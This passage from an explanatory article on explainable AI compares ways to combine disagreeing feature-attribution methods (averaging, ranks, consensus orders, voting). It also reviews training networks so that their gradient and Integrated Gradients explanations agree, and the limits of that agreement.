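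In both experiments, the explanations disagreed about whether the prediction was right, whereas SHAP and IG disagree about why the model made it. A user can't infer from a disagreement between SHAP and IG alone that the prediction is doubtful.

### Averaging and voting

Practitioners can avoid choosing between the methods by combining them, as one participant in the online study proposed. *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (2025) is part of the research on how to do this. The result depends on whether they average scores or ranks, as the earlier hypothetical scores for hour 3 of the patient record show.

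| Input | IG | Leave-one-out | Average score | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | +0.30 | +0.15 | +0.225 | 1.5 |
| Heart rate | +0.20 | −0.18 | +0.01 | 1.5 |
| Systolic pressure | −0.12 | −0.02 | −0.07 | 4 |
| Creatinine | +0.08 | +0.09 | +0.085 | 3.5 |
| Temperature | +0.04 | +0.05 | +0.045 | 4.5 |

Both methods put heart rate in their top two, but one gives it a positive score and the other a negative score, so its average is the smallest of all. Averaging raw scores also gives more weight to whichever method produces larger numbers. Averaging the ranks keeps heart rate joint first, but it hides the opposite signs, which most of the interviewed data scientists would consider a conflict because they indicate whether heart rate raised or lowered the risk.

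A more cautious rule keeps only the comparisons between inputs on which all the methods agree. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) describes such consensus partial orders as a way to combine explanations of equally accurate models. Applied to the two methods here, the rule places lactate and heart rate above the other three inputs and creatinine above temperature. It leaves open the order of lactate and heart rate, and where blood pressure belongs among the last three.

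Averaging can also discard useful information. In the earlier model with two redundant inputs, the Shapley values were 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, and the leave-one-out scores were 0, 0 and 0.2. The averages, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.2, neither divide up the output nor give the effect of removing each input. But the gap between the two sets of scores shows that the first two inputs can replace each other. *XALIGN* (2026), which presents a visual tool for comparing explanations, also treats disagreement as a source of insight into the model.

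The result of a vote also depends on which methods are included. In a panel of IG, GradientSHAP, gradient-times-input and leave-one-out, the first three are related and can outvote the fourth. Replacing two of those three with other forms of ablation could reverse the majority without any change in the model.

### Training a model so that its explanations agree

Schwarzschild and colleagues instead changed the model. During training, they computed two explanations $E_1$ and $E_2$ of each example and rewarded the network for making them similar:

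$$L=(1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{task}}-\lambda\bigl[\mu\,s(E_1,E_2)+(1-\mu)\,p(E_1,E_2)\bigr].$$

$\ell_{\text{task}}$ is the usual classification loss, $s$ is Spearman's rho and $p$ is Pearson's r. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much agreement counts relative to accuracy, and $\mu$ divides the reward between the two correlations. The published formula has a plus sign before the second term, which would reward disagreement. Both correlations are necessary because scores can be nearly proportional but have different ranks, or have the same ranks but very different sizes. Ranks change in jumps, so they have no useful gradient, and the researchers used a smooth approximation of them.

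The chosen pair was plain gradients and Integrated Gradients (IG). The two match if the network has the same gradient everywhere on IG's path, as a linear model does. This applies to IG's average gradient, before IG multiplies it by the input's distance from the baseline.

The experiments used small networks on three tabular datasets with six or seven features. On California Housing with $\lambda=0.5$, pairwise rank agreement between gradients and IG rose from 87% to 96% on test data. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not used in training, also rose from 56% to 79% (Kendall's tau from 0.12 to 0.58).

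The next table gives test accuracy in percent, with $\mu=0.75$ wherever the agreement term was in use.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Network, λ = 0 | Network, λ = 0.5 | Network, λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 74.4 | 79.1 | 79.0 | 77.9 |
| California Housing | 81.5 | 84.9 | 83.2 | 82.5 |
| Electricity | 73.3 | 81.3 | 80.1 | 79.0 |

Schwarzschild and colleagues consider the loss of accuracy acceptable because the networks remain more accurate than logistic regression. But on California Housing, the network with $\lambda=0.5$ lost half of its advantage, and when the agreement term used only Pearson's r, its accuracy fell to 80.3%, below logistic regression. In that case, a team might as well use logistic regression, for which SHAP, IG and ablation agree exactly on the log-odds if they share a baseline.

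Training with the agreement term made the networks more nearly linear. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters, had a similar effect on linearity but hardly improved agreement, so the agreement term does more than make the model more linear. None of the experiments involved sequences. The closest result for text comes from Jukić and colleagues, whose tying penalty raised agreement for an LSTM and, less strongly, for DistilBERT.

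### Agreeing on a wrong answer

Combining explanations or training for consensus does not show that the resulting explanation is faithful, because methods can share an error. In the time series benchmark by Ismail and colleagues, methods with quite different formulas made the same mistake of highlighting uninformative features, and averaging them would have preserved it. On BERT, gradient-times-input and IG with a zero baseline missed most of the single planted tokens that gradient length found. If the first two highlighted the same wrong words, a majority vote among the three methods would select those words instead of the planted token.

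A network trained for agreement may also learn to produce matching but uninformative explanations. To test this, Schwarzschild and colleagues added one random column for each real feature and counted how often at least one random column appeared in an explanation's top five. With random rankings, this would happen more than 98% of the time. Agreement training lowered the rate from 11.8% to 9.1% for LIME on Electricity, and from 43.1% to 0.1% for SmoothGrad on Bank Marketing. They conclude that the training does not corrupt explanations, but for SHAP on California Housing the rate rose from 8.7% to 20.4%. The test also can't detect errors in how the real features are ranked, so a method that put them in exactly the wrong order would pass if it ranked the random columns last.

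The best reply to the objection is that consensus can make an explanation more stable even if it doesn't make it more faithful. Suppose several methods estimate the same true score, each with an error of variance $\sigma^2$, and any two errors have a correlation of $\rho$. The average of $m$ methods then has an error variance of

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{m}\right).$$

Averaging four methods with independent errors reduces the variance to a quarter of its original value. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 0.625 of its original value, and adding more methods cannot bring it below half. Averaging therefore makes sense for repeated runs of KernelSHAP, whose sampling errors are independent. It makes less sense for IG and leave-one-out, which do not estimate a common true score.

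Agreement training makes explanations more stable in the sense that they depend less on the choice of method. Two auditors using different software would give a rejected loan applicant much the same reasons, and neither could get a more convenient answer by switching methods. Schwarzschild and colleagues claim no more than this. They describe consensus as a sanity check that doesn't in itself make a model more interpretable, and they did not test whether people make better decisions with such a model.
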